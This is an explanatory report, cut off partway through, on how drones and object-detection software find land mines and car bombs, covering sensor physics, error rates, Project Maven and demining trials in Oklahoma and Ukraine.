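# Recognition of car bombs and land mines by drones, and the risks of error

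## What does it mean for a drone to recognise a threat?

Armed forces and demining organisations fly drones that carry cameras, heat sensors and radar. Software then searches the data for objects of interest and assigns them to classes such as "mine" or "truck". The military calls such software automatic target recognition. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), a paper on a Lockheed Martin system for reading satellite and aerial images, uses the term as a synonym for what computer scientists call object detection and classification.

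Land mines and car bombs are two of the threats people hope to find with drones, but they pose different problems. A mine has a shape and material that software can look for, while a car bomb usually looks like any other car. Someone may walk onto a field or fire at a vehicle because of the software's output, so it matters what "recognise" means.

### Land mines and car bombs

Under the Mine Ban Convention of 1997, a mine is a munition placed under, on or near the ground that explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close. The convention bans anti-personnel mines, which are set off by a person, but not anti-vehicle mines. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), a yearly survey by the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions, also counts home-made devices as anti-personnel mines if a person triggers them. Nobody can aim a mine at a particular person, and one laid against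 soldiers can kill a farmer decades later. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or wounded at least 6,929 people in 2025, a five-year high, and about 84% of them were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

Mines vary in size and casing. *Explosive Ordnance Guide for Ukraine* (Seddon, 2025) describes the Soviet-designed PMN as possibly the most common anti-personnel mine ever made. It is a disc 112 millimetres across, usually made of brown bakelite, and contains enough metal for a metal detector to find it fairly easily. The PMN-2 is 120 millimetres across and has a plastic case, usually green. Anti-vehicle mines are much bigger. The metal-bodied TM-62M is 320 millimetres across and the plastic TM-62P3 is 310. With one of its fuzes, the TM-62P3 contains so little metal that specialists disagree about how easy it is to detect. Any of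 these mines may lie in plain view on a road or be hidden under soil and several seasons of grass.

A car bomb, or VBIED (vehicle-borne improvised explosive device), is a vehicle that carries a home-made bomb and serves as the weapon. The *IED Lexicon* of the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) defines it as "An IED delivered by or concealed in a ground-based vehicle", so the definition depends on what the vehicle carries and not on how it looks. Car bombs first became common in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, according to the *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD). Vehicles appealed to armed groups because they move, can carry a large charge and are an everyday sight. Most car bombs are ordinary cars, vans or lorries. Some groups also bolt armour onto them for suicide attacks on bases and checkpoints, and the GICHD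 guide shows a civilian lorry with sheet metal over its cab.

### From image to report

Suppose a drone photographs a field from a height at which each pixel covers one centimetre of ground. A TM-62M on the surface then fills a circle about 32 pixels wide, and a PMN fills one about 11 pixels wide. The camera turns the scene into a grid of numbers, which has already lost some information to blur, shadow and grass.

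The software next picks out candidate regions, patches of the image that might contain an object. An older program might take every spot warmer or brighter than the ground around it, while many newer ones place thousands of trial boxes across the picture. For each candidate the software computes features, which are measurements such as the direction of edges, the roundness of an outline or the texture of a surface. It combines these into a score for every class on its list, usually between 0 and 1. One patch might score 0.71 for "anti-vehicle mine" and 0.12 for "stone". These scores are often not probabilities, though they look like them. Unless someone has checked the scores against what was really there and adjusted them to fit, a score of 0.71 does not mean that 71 in 100 such patches hold a mine.

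The software then reports a detection if the score is above a threshold. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, the software reports our patch as a box on a screen or a point on a map. Depending on the system, a person may then look at the picture and send a team, or a machine may act by itself.

Some detectors combine the middle steps. The YOLO family ("you only look once") produces boxes and class scores in a single pass through a neural network, which makes it fast. *YOLOatr* (2025) adapts YOLO to small objects against cluttered backgrounds in thermal images, and uses a smaller network for speed.

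A detector can report only the classes on its list. It either misses any other object or labels it as the class it most resembles. Seddon gives an example, intended for human readers, of the UDSh, a Russian smoke pot 318 millimetres across that people easily mistake for a TM-62M mine. The two differ in width by two millimetres, which is a fifth of a pixel in our picture. A prominent fuze with a green plastic cap and some subtle details of the body distinguish them. A detector with a class for the mine but none for the smoke pot would either label the smoke pot a mine or report nothing.

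### From templates to Project Maven

*GATR* traces automatic target recognition back to the search for enemy aircraft in radar data during the Second World War. After the war, engineers extended it to optical and infrared images, for aiming weapons, reconnaissance and navigation. The simplest method was template matching, in which a program slid a stored picture of the target, or of its radar echo, across the image in search of a match. A tank no longer matches its template if it turns or stands half under a tree, so each target needed many templates.

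Researchers later tried to get round this. The American MSTAR programme of the 1990s used a model-based method on radar images of ground vehicles. The method predicted how a vehicle would look from a given angle and compared the prediction with the image. Other researchers designed features by hand. One well-known set from 2005, histograms of oriented gradients, counts the directions of edges in small cells of a picture, and a separate statistical program learns which counts go with which class. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the radar branch of the field, cites both kinds of work.

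With neural networks, engineers no longer design features by hand. People draw boxes round objects in thousands of images and label each one, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights until its own boxes and labels agree with theirs. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) credits deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, with rapid progress in detecting small objects in infrared images, which researchers have studied for about 30 years. The hard work is now collecting and labelling examples. Because a network learns what a mine or a truck looks like only from these examples, differences between the field in front of the drone and the fields in the training images matter a good deal.

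Labelled images were also central to Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because it had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, cites an estimate that drones sent back 327,000 hours of video in 2011, or 37 years of continuous viewing. The estimate for 2017 was about 700,000 hours for the command responsible for the Middle East alone. When Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, watched video from small drones in Baghdad in 2016 and asked who was analysing it, he was told that no one was. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Maven, told a conference in 2017 that hiring another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

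Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was to process drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS). Work asked for a data-labelling effort and for algorithms that would provide "object detection, classification, and alerts", so that analysts would have less video to watch and commanders would get more useful information. Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, said that the immediate focus was 38 classes of object and that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time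 soon".

The Project Maven team met its deadline by sending an object-recognition program to the Middle East in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The program analysed video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. The early software drew boxes round vehicles, buildings and people, none of which is a threat in itself. Many of the boxes were false, and the special forces who tried the software were unimpressed but could see its potential.

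### What a class label leaves open

Engineers have long distinguished between detecting, recognising and identifying a target, all of which everyday speech calls "recognising". *Birth and evolution of visionics* (Wiseman, 1992) sketches how, in the late 1950s, John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, linked the detail in an image to what an observer could tell from it. The measure of detail is the number of line pairs, each one dark stripe and one light, that the imager can resolve across the target's smallest dimension. *Detection, Recognition, Identification*, a guide from the camera vendor Kintronics, gives the usual figures. To succeed half the time, an observer needs about one line pair to detect that something is there, four to recognise its general type (a car and not a person) and 6.4 to identify the particular one.

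A line pair takes at least two pixels, so our PMN, which is 11 pixels wide, has room for five and a half. By Johnson's figures, an observer would recognise it more often than not but identify it less than half the time. This estimate is rough at best, because the figures describe people looking at displays. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, also call the criteria fundamentally flawed, because they depend only on the finest detail an imager can resolve and not on how well it renders coarser detail. The levels have held up better than the numbers. Self, Miller and Dixon revised the definitions in a US Army report, which lists four levels: detection, classification, recognition and identification. On a road, an observer might first see that something is there, then that it is a wheeled vehicle, then that it is a pickup truck,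 and finally what make and model it is.

Deminers use "detection" differently from engineers. IMAS's *Glossary of mine action terms definitions and abbreviations* (2019), part of the International Mine Action Standards, defines it as the discovery by any means of the presence of explosive ordnance, which covers mines, cluster munitions, unexploded shells and similar items. A box drawn round a stone may count as a detection for an engineer, but it does not meet this definition.

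A judgement that a vehicle is hostile is an inference from context, to which the image contributes only a part, so it is not a further level of recognition that a sharper camera could reach. To train a network to recognise car bombs, people would have to label images using information from outside them, such as an explosion, a search of the boot or an informant's report. If two white saloons look identical in their images but one has explosives under the back seat, any program that works from the image alone must give both the same score. At most it can learn signs associated with bombs, such as a low-riding chassis or an approach to a checkpoint, but builders' vans also ride low and approach checkpoints. Even the driver's conduct may reveal nothing, because the driver may be what the UNMAS lexicon calls a "proxy", someone who delivers a bomb under coercion or without knowing it.

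The armoured lorry is a partial exception. Steel plates over a cab are visible, so a network could learn "lorry with improvised armour" as a class. Near a front line where one side builds such lorries as bombs, identifying one as a bomb may take only a small further inference, but that inference depends on knowledge of the battle.

With mines, the gap between naming an object and recognising a threat is narrower, because a live PMN in the grass is dangerous whoever laid it and for whatever reason. But some objects that look like mines are harmless. Armies make inert replicas for training, and the OZM-72, which jumps into the air before it explodes, very likely leaves its casing in the ground. For a buried mine, a camera may detect only indirect signs, such as the discarded styrofoam packaging and arming keys that Seddon mentions. A report based on such signs concerns the area more than any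 one object. The Mine Ban Convention allows for this by defining a "mined area" as one that is dangerous because of the presence or suspected presence of mines.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whatever the class, each candidate object has one of four possible outcomes. In an invented example, a drone surveys land containing 1,000 distinct objects, of which 100 are mines and the rest are stones, tins and scrap. The threshold is 0.5.

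| | Software reports a mine | Software reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| Harmless object | 45 false alarms | 855 correct rejections | 900 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real mines that the software reports, here 80 / 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of its reports that are real mines, here 80 / (80 + 45), or 64%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it reports as mines, here 45 / 900, or 5%. Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse. The software reports only 5% of the harmless objects as mines, but 36% of its reports are false. That 36% would rise if mines were rarer, even with the same software.

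Correct rejections are hard to count outside an invented example, because bare ground isn't divided into separate objects. People who test mine detectors therefore often report false alarms per unit of area instead. If the objects in our example lay on ten hectares, the 5% false-alarm rate would be equivalent to 4.5 false alarms per hectare.

The operator can move the threshold without touching the rest of the software. In the same invented survey, three settings might give these results:

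| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate (share of harmless objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 85% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 95% | 35% | 20% |

Lowering the threshold makes the software report objects with lower scores, some of which are mines. Going from 0.8 to 0.5 finds 30 more mines but adds 36 false alarms, a little over one per mine. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 finds another 15 mines but adds 135 false alarms, or nine per mine. The ratio rises because the mines found at lower thresholds are the ones that look most like stones. No threshold removes both kinds of error; that would require better images or better training. A recall figure means little without the number of false alarms, since a program that reports every object has a recall of 100%.

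Someone has to establish which alarms were false. The UNMAS lexicon classes an incident as "False" if it was reported in good faith as an explosive device and was found to be a false alarm only after disposal specialists had dealt with it. A deminer can dig up a tin and record the error, but if the response to the alarm was a missile, there may be little left to examine.

### Cues and triggers

In the work for which the Pentagon set up Maven, the software flags part of an image, and a person decides what it shows and whether it matters. A false alarm then takes up some of an analyst's time. If analysts look only at the parts the software flags, nobody examines the rest of the video, so human review catches false alarms much more readily than misses.

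Maven's later form, the Maven Smart System, still works by cueing, but much closer to the use of weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how computer vision highlights images for intelligence analysts, soldiers choose the targets, and the software passes each strike request up the chain of command for approval. In exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff to draw on. Army leaders hope that firing units will reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people did that alone, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The software would still only give cues, but people would have little time to question them.

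In systems at the other end, the output triggers the action. One example is the Russian PTKM-1R, an anti-vehicle mine rather than a drone. It carries acoustic and seismic sensors and launches a munition that attacks the vehicle from above. Seddon cautions that little is known about it, but its manufacturers claim that it can classify and select targets, giving priority to armoured vehicles. If the claim is true, no one reviews the classification before the explosion, and a false alarm results in an attack on the wrong vehicle.

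The harm an error does depends on the setting, and three settings matter most here. The first is humanitarian mine survey, where organisations work out which land is dangerous, usually after the fighting has moved on. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the demining charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG). Days or weeks can pass between a drone's flight and anyone stepping onto the ground, so there is time to investigate false alarms, but a mine that everyone misses may stay in a field that a family later ploughs. The second is military route clearance, where soldiers search a road for mines and bombs before a convoy uses it. They have far less time and may accept some risk of a miss to keep moving. The third is attack on vehicles, where a classification helps decide whether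 to fire at a car or lorry. A false alarm can kill the people inside, and a miss can let a bomb through to a checkpoint.

Humanitarian deminers keep their distance from the military settings. Under IMAS, they clear improvised devices only for humanitarian purposes and where active hostilities have ceased. IMAS does not count military campaigns against such devices as mine action, because those campaigns include attacks on the networks behind the bombs, and taking part would compromise the deminers' neutrality. The same detector may be used in all three settings, but a threshold that suits a survey team with a month to dig up false alarms such as tins could be indefensible for a crew that has a minute to decide whether to fire a missile.

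## What can a drone's sensors reveal about a mine?

The sensors that deminers usually fly on drones measure some difference between a mine and the ground around it, for instance in colour, temperature, iron content or the way it reflects radio waves. They do not detect the explosive itself. Many harmless objects differ from the ground in the same ways, and rain, plant growth or the wrong time of day can erase any of these differences.

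A few instruments respond to the explosive itself. Nuclear quadrupole resonance, for example, uses radio pulses to detect the molecules of particular explosives. But *Land Release Research Agenda* (Rabie and Basto, 2026), a GICHD survey of open problems in demining, describes handheld and vehicle-mounted systems. A metal casing shields the explosive from these systems, and each reading takes a long time.

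### Colour, heat and reflected light

A colour camera is the cheapest of the drone sensors and usually the sharpest. It records visible light from exposed surfaces, so an analyst or a program can use an object's outline, colour and markings. Even a thin layer of soil hides these features, leaving only indirect signs such as freshly turned earth.

Partial cover also makes objects harder to identify. The Demining Research Community, an American non-profit, has laid inert munitions at recorded positions on a test field in Pawnee, Oklahoma. In *A False-Positive-Centric Framework for Object Detection Disambiguation*, Baur and Nitsche (2025) could identify all 31 visible objects on one plot by shape and size on the day they were laid. A year later, 33 objects were visible, but they could identify only 24. Plants and dirt partly covered eight of the other nine, and one blended into the background.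 These counts exclude objects that soil or plants covered completely, so the real loss was greater. For *A UAV-Based VNIR Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset for Landmine and UXO Detection*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) flew over the same field after its first year. By then rainwater had flooded several objects, and some buried ones had resurfaced. In *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, Baur built a model that estimates a detector's recall from the height and density of the vegetation, which could help a survey team choose the season for a flight.

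The number of pixels on an object falls with the square of the drone's height. Baur and Nitsche could identify essentially every uncovered object once it filled 125 pixels. A PMN photographed at one centimetre per pixel fills just under 100 pixels. By their formula, a DJI Mavic 3E, a common quadcopter, would have to come down to about 33 metres to put 125 pixels on a PMN. The formula ignores motion blur and assumes that nothing covers the mine, so a drone on a real survey would have to fly lower.

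A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which depends mainly on their temperature. Mines show up because they warm and cool at a different rate from the soil. A surface's temperature swings more over a day if it has low thermal inertia, √(kρc), where k is how well the material conducts heat, ρ is its density and c is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. The PFM-1, a small plastic mine scattered by aircraft, warms quickly in early sunshine. Researchers at Binghamton University used this rapid warming to find every PFM-1 in a randomised test minefield with a cheap thermal drone flying at 10 metres, according to *Review of approaches to the use of unmanned aerial vehicles*.

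A mine that warms faster than the soil in the morning generally also cools faster in the evening, so it is warmer than the soil for part of the day and colder for another part. In between, usually twice a day, the two temperatures are equal, and a thermal image taken then shows no contrast. Earlier work that Baur and Nitsche cite found better contrast just after sunrise and just before sunset, when temperatures change fast.

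Cloud weakens the thermal contrast between a mine and its surroundings because it blocks direct sun. In *MineInsight*, Malizia, Hamesse and colleagues (2025) drove a ground robot past 15 mines and 20 everyday objects under constant cloud. The thermal background was uniform on one track, but on another, gaps in the leaf litter exposed damp soil and produced thermal contrasts that a detector could mistake for objects. A thermal camera can sometimes detect a buried mine, because the mine interrupts the flow of heat and changes the temperature of the surface above it. According to Rabie and Basto, this works only for shallow objects in arid ground, in the right weather and at the right time of day.

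Multispectral cameras measure reflected light in a few broad bands, some of them outside the visible range, and hyperspectral cameras measure it in hundreds of narrow ones. The result for each pixel is a curve of reflectance against wavelength, which depends on the material. Living leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly, so a green plastic that matches grass to the eye may still stand out. One common way to compare a pixel's curve *p* with a reference curve *r* is to treat both as lists of numbers and compute the angle between them:

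θ = arccos [ (p · r) / (‖p‖ ‖r‖) ]

If a shadow halves every value in *p*, the angle stays the same, so the method tolerates uneven light. Lekhak and colleagues flew a 270-band camera at about 20 metres and compared the spectrum it recorded for a PFM-1 with one measured by an instrument on the ground. The angle between the two was about 3.4 degrees over most of the range, so the drone recorded the mine's spectrum quite accurately.

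However, mud or leaves on a mine replace its spectrum with their own, and a pixel larger than the mine mixes the mine's spectrum with that of its surroundings. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and Bhatta (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection*, also warn that so few pixels show a mine that a method can score well on a standard measure, the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate, even when most of its detections are false alarms.

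### Iron, conductors and buried boundaries

To find a buried mine, deminers need a signal that passes through soil. A magnetometer measures the Earth's magnetic field, which iron and most steels distort. Plastic, aluminium and copper have practically no effect on it. For a small object, the distortion falls with the cube of the distance, so height is critical. The Demining Research Community lists magnetometer flights in Oklahoma at 1 metre, 50 centimetres and 20 centimetres. Over an object buried 10 centimetres deep, the sensor is 1.1 metres away on the highest flight and 0.3 metres away on the lowest, so the signal is about 49 times as strong on the lowest flight (1.1 / 0.3, cubed). Few real minefields are flat and bare enough for a drone to fly at 20 centimetres.

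The drone's motors and wiring add their own magnetic fields to the sensor's readings. *A Drone-mounted magnetometer system for automatic interference removal and landmine detection* (2025) describes one algorithm that removes this interference and another that flags unusual stretches in the remaining signal. The second needs no list of munitions, which saves an expert's time, but it also means a buried ploughshare could set it off. Large scrap can also create an anomaly wide enough to hide a nearby mine. The developers of one demining system told Uncrewed Systems Technology (*Dropla mine countermeasures*) that a 50-kilogram piece of metal shows up as an anomaly three to six metres across.

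Drone-mounted magnetometers work well in favourable cases. Coordinates, a magazine on positioning and mapping, describes a test in which a drone flying 1 metre above the ground located 21 of 25 mines buried 15 to 50 centimetres deep. Results depend on how much iron the mines contain, and Rabie and Basto call magnetometers ineffective for most anti-personnel mines. A steel-bodied TM-62M is a much better target. In May 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry began training its demining units to fly magnetometers, according to *Demining from air* (2026), a report from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.net. The main attraction is that the drone goes into the field before any person does, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine trains demining specialists to use unique drone-mounted magnetometers* (2026) explains.

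An ordinary metal detector works by electromagnetic induction. Its coil produces a changing magnetic field, which drives small electric currents in any conductor nearby, and the detector picks up the field these currents produce. It can therefore detect aluminium and copper as well as iron. But the field weakens on the way to the object and again on the way back, so the signal from a small object well away from the coil falls with roughly the sixth power of the distance. Doubling the distance divides the signal by about 64. This is the main reason deminers still sweep the coil by hand a few centimetres above the soil. Mineral-rich soils also produce a signal of their own.

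Ground-penetrating radar needs no metal. It sends radio pulses into the ground and records echoes from the boundaries between materials. The strength of an echo depends on relative permittivity, ε, a measure of how much a material slows radio waves. For a pulse that meets a boundary head-on, the reflected share of its amplitude is

R = (√ε₁ − √ε₂) / (√ε₁ + √ε₂)

If dry sand has a permittivity of 4 and a plastic mine has a permittivity of 3, the mine reflects about 7% of the amplitude of a radar pulse that reaches it. The surface of the sand reflects about 33%, nearly five times as much, because the pulse arrives there from air, which has a permittivity of 1. A shallow plastic mine therefore returns a faint echo just after the strong one from the surface, and stones, roots and air pockets return echoes too.

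Wet soil, especially clay, conducts electricity and absorbs the radar pulse on its way down and back. Water also raises the soil's permittivity, which should make a plastic mine reflect more strongly, but the absorption usually matters more. A drone's height causes further losses. An antenna on a cart is almost touching the soil and passes much of its energy into it, whereas a pulse from a drone spreads out before it reaches the ground and loses more energy to reflection at the surface.

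### The same field, 34 datasets

Most published results come from different test fields with different targets, so it is hard to tell whether a sensor did well or the test was easy. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (May 2026) avoids this problem by comparing 34 datasets from the Oklahoma field. Five universities, two companies and the Demining Research Community collected the data. They flew cameras, laser scanners, magnetometers and radar, and tested handheld detectors and a radar cart for comparison.

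The field contains 143 objects at depths from the surface down to 20 centimetres. About a fifth are mines, 27 anti-personnel and two anti-tank. The rest include grenades, artillery projectiles, submunitions and home-made bombs. The designers also added metal clutter, and dug and refilled some holes without burying anything in them. *An Accessible Seeded Field for Humanitarian Mine Action Research* (2023) explains that these empty holes help to separate the signature of disturbed soil from that of a munition.

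A beep from a metal detector and a sharp photograph of a mortar bomb are both "detections", though the photograph tells a deminer much more. The comparison therefore grades each detection on a three-level index that Baur and Nitsche devised:

- An anomaly is anything at the target's position that differs from the background, such as a warm spot or a beep.
- An identifiable anomaly also has a shape, size or feature that an expert would associate with the munition.
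- A unique identifiable anomaly is one that an expert would be unlikely to confuse with anything else.

The higher the level, the fewer false alarms one should expect. A PMN seldom reaches the top level because from above it looks like an ice-hockey puck, while a mortar bomb has a distinctive outline even in a fairly coarse image. When Baur and Nitsche applied the index to objects visible on the surface, colour cameras came out well ahead:

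| Camera | Average pixel size | Anomaly | Identifiable | Uniquely identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.27 cm | 382 of 382 (100%) | 369 (96.6%) | 182 (47.6%) |
| Thermal | 0.90 cm | 237 of 247 (96.0%) | 65 (26.3%) | 4 (1.6%) |
| Multispectral | 1.17 cm | 100 of 120 (83.3%) | 51 (42.5%) | 0 (0%) |

The counts combine several flights, so most objects are counted more than once. Colour cameras also had the advantage of smaller pixels, but this explains only part of the gap. Baur and Nitsche could identify every object in colour images with 125 pixels on the object, but only about 60% of objects in thermal images with 200 pixels. Most munitions in the thermal images appeared only as warm or cold blobs.

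The full comparison gives similar figures for colour images, with 94.8% of surface items detected and 45.4% of targets uniquely identifiable. Below the surface, handheld induction detectors and magnetometers found more than 95% of ferrous items but less than 10% of plastic ones. Only radar did better on buried plastic, detecting 55.6% from a cart and 18.2% from a drone. In a talk included in *Field testing and evaluation* (Kryvova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), Baur added that laser scanning and synthetic aperture radar (radar that combines echoes along the flight path into an image) did not reliably detect any of the items. Magnetometers, induction detectors and ground-penetrating radar never got beyond the lowest level of the index. One artillery projectile showed up in 39 of 42 sets of results, so detection can depend as much on the target as on the sensor.

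These percentages probably overstate how well the sensors would do in a real search, because Baur and Nitsche graded objects whose positions they already knew. That is easier than searching a field for objects at unknown positions. The cart and the drone also carried different radars over different plots, so height may not explain the whole difference between their results. The radar percentages may also come from only a few objects, since 5 out of 9 is 55.6% and 2 out of 11 is 18.2%.

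A level on the index also doesn't measure the number of false alarms. According to Rabie and Basto, metal detectors give up to 100 false alarms for each real item, or more in cluttered or mineral-rich ground. A handheld detector that finds 95% of ferrous munitions may therefore still leave deminers digging up a lot of scrap.

### The UNDP trial in Ukraine

The closest thing to a field test took place in central Ukraine in May 2024, when the UN Development Programme (UNDP) invited seven organisations to search for munitions with drones. According to Crowther and Shepel's *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine*, the organisers used real munitions with the explosive removed. They placed 27 on 1.44 hectares with trenches and varied vegetation, to imitate land known to be mined. They placed another six on 5.75 hectares, to imitate land that people suspect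 is mined but that is mostly clear, where false alarms matter most.

Each team had two days to cover both areas. All seven surveyed the smaller one, but four never surveyed the larger one because of faulty equipment, strong wind and wartime bans on flying, one of which lasted a whole day. That left only three teams in the part of the trial best suited to measuring false alarms. One of them found the only PFM-1 in the larger area's 5.75 hectares, using a combination of sensors and object-recognition software.

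Crowther and Shepel report these results for the smaller area (a dash means that they give no figure):

| Team | Sensors | Metal | Plastic | Surface | Buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation 4 | Cameras only | 57% | 62% | 78% | – |
| Organisation 7 | Cameras and magnetometer | 71% | 54% | – | 67% |
| Organisation 5 | Cameras, magnetometer and electromagnetic scanner | 50% | – | – | 44% |

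The team with only cameras did best on surface items and plastic, and the team that added a magnetometer did best on metal and buried items, as the physics of the sensors would suggest. UNDP's *Humanitarian mine action trials show promise of innovation in Ukraine* (2024) reported results "as high as 78%" for surface items, around 70% for metal and buried ones and 62% for plastic. These are the best scores in each category from two different teams, and no single team achieved them all.

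The percentages are also based on few objects. They are consistent with a total of 27 items, 14 metal and 13 plastic, with 18 on the surface and nine buried. Organisation 7's 67% would then be six of the nine buried items.

The organisers could lay the munitions only the day before the trial, so fresh earth and dying plants probably revealed some of the buried ones. By the arithmetic above, the team with only cameras found 16 items, 14 on the surface and two buried or half-buried. A camera would be much less likely to find those two after a season of rain and new growth. Crowther and Shepel recommend leaving the items in the ground for a week, a month or longer before testing.

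The other flaw was that the range was full of old scrap metal that nobody had mapped beforehand. A magnetometer that responds to a buried shell fragment is working correctly, but the scorer has no record of anything at that spot and counts a false alarm. The false-alarm rates therefore depended partly on how much scrap was in the range, and the same equipment would have had different rates on a different range.

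### Later trials

In June 2025, the Swiss demining foundation FSD tested a drone-mounted ground-penetrating radar in Ukraine on targets that had been buried for more than six months, which avoided the problem of fresh digging. Kryvova and colleagues report that the radar detected all the targets. However, wet soil increased the number of false alarms, and false satellite-navigation signals ("spoofing") made the drone crash, which delayed the tests in tall grass and on frozen ground. Analysts needed 30 to 40 minutes for each 25-square-metre box, so one hectare would take at least 200 hours. FSD describes the system as suited to metallic mines in dry, uniform soil with low vegetation, so detecting every target does not show that it would detect plastic mines.

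The same presentation covers trials of APEX, an induction detector on a push cart that compares each signal with a library of known munitions. Its operators could dismiss between 80% and 98% of the clutter that they would have had to dig up with a conventional large-loop detector. The 98% figure came from a field of metal TM-62M mines. But APEX cannot detect the PFM-1 or the plastic TM-62P3, and it depends on people pushing it slowly over the ground.

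In June 2026, UNDP and Ukrainian ministries held another exercise, in which teams chose their own mix of drones, robots and machines to survey two areas of supposedly contaminated land. According to Odessa Journal's *Drones, robots and AI trialed in Ukraine’s humanitarian demining exercise* (2026), the organisers wanted to see how the technologies performed as a single process as well as individually.

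### Buried plastic and the limits of combining sensors

Mines with little metal, such as the PMN-2, the TM-62P3 with a low-metal fuze and the PFM-1, remain hard to find once soil covers them. Crowther and Shepel conclude that none of the systems in the UNDP trial could reliably detect buried plastic items. Small mines of any material are also hard to find under thick vegetation, at least with cameras.

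One remedy is to use several sensors together, which helps only if they miss different mines. Suppose two sensors each detect 80 of 100 mines, and a team investigates every detection from either one. If their failures are unrelated, the second sensor detects 16 of the 20 mines that the first one missed, and recall rises to 96%. If both miss the same 20, recall stays at 80% and the second sensor adds only false alarms.

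Both outcomes seem to have occurred in the UNDP trial. The best team found 78% of the surface items in the smaller area, but every surface item was found by at least one team, so the teams missed different items. For buried items, the teams together found only 60% over both areas. If the counts worked out above are right, that is six out of ten, and Organisation 7 found all six, so six more teams with a variety of cameras and other sensors added none.

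A team can also require two sensors to agree before it digs, which reduces false alarms but misses more mines. Handheld detectors that combine induction with radar often work this way, using the radar to check what the induction coil has picked up. Rabie and Basto report that these detectors can reduce false alarms to about 40 per real item in coarse, dry soil, but that the figure may still be 100 to 1,000 in poor soil. SPIE's *The influence of soil properties on landmine detection* reports that the radar removed a similar share of false alarms in every soil tested, but wrongly dismissed more real mines as the soil became more difficult.

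Combining sensors helps little in finding buried plastic mines. A colour camera can't detect them once the soil has settled, and a magnetometer has no iron to detect. Handheld induction detectors found fewer than 10% of such mines in Oklahoma. If an airborne one found 10%, which is a generous assumption, and the drone's radar found 18.2%, the two together would detect about 26%, assuming that their failures are unrelated. Adding a thermal camera to a colour camera also does little for mines under tall grass, because the grass blocks both. A magnetometer would help a lot there if the mines are steel TM-62Ms, but hardly at all if they are PMN-2s.

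## How does software find mines in images, and does it work in new places?

Colour cameras show surface mines better than other drone sensors, but a large survey can produce thousands of photographs, and a mine may fill only a few dozen pixels of one. Object detectors, the programs that search these photographs, find most visible mines when the images resemble their training images, but far fewer in unfamiliar places. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) trained 35 detectors on images from Italy and tested them on images from the United States, where 31 missed more than half of the mines.

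### Training a detector

A detector learns from labelled images. *AMLID* (Gallagher and Oughton, 2025) describes a public set of 12,078 labelled drone images of 21 types of inert mine, all lying on the surface at one site in Leavenworth, Kansas. Automatic labelling tools built for everyday objects failed on the mines, so people drew boxes around the mines by hand, and a second person checked a random tenth of the boxes.

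Training usually starts with a network that can already find everyday objects, such as cars and dogs, in ordinary photographs. This network responds to edges, textures and shapes, so it needs fewer pictures of mines than an untrained one would. The training program adjusts the network's weights slightly after each batch of mine images and goes through the whole training set repeatedly, often 50 or 100 times. It may also flip images, change their brightness or join several into a mosaic to make the training images more varied.

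Developers also set aside validation images, which they use to decide which version of the network to keep, and test images, which they use only for the final score. Frames taken a fraction of a second apart in a video are almost identical. If developers divide the images at random, near-copies of training images end up in the test set, and the score partly measures how well the network memorized its training images.

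### From photograph to map

Many detectors take in images only 640 pixels across. A 24-megapixel photograph might measure 6,000 by 4,000 pixels. If each pixel covers one centimetre of ground, a PMN-2 mine, which is 12 centimetres wide, spans 12 pixels. Shrinking the whole photograph to 640 pixels across leaves the mine little more than one pixel wide. The usual remedy is tiling, in which the software cuts the photograph into pieces and searches each at full resolution. Square tiles of 640 pixels that overlap by 64 would divide this photograph into 77. Because of the overlap, a mine cut by the edge of one tile appears whole in the next.

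In each tile the detector predicts boxes with scores, often several for the same mine. To remove the duplicates, the software measures how much two boxes overlap:

IoU (intersection over union) = area that both boxes share / total area that they cover together

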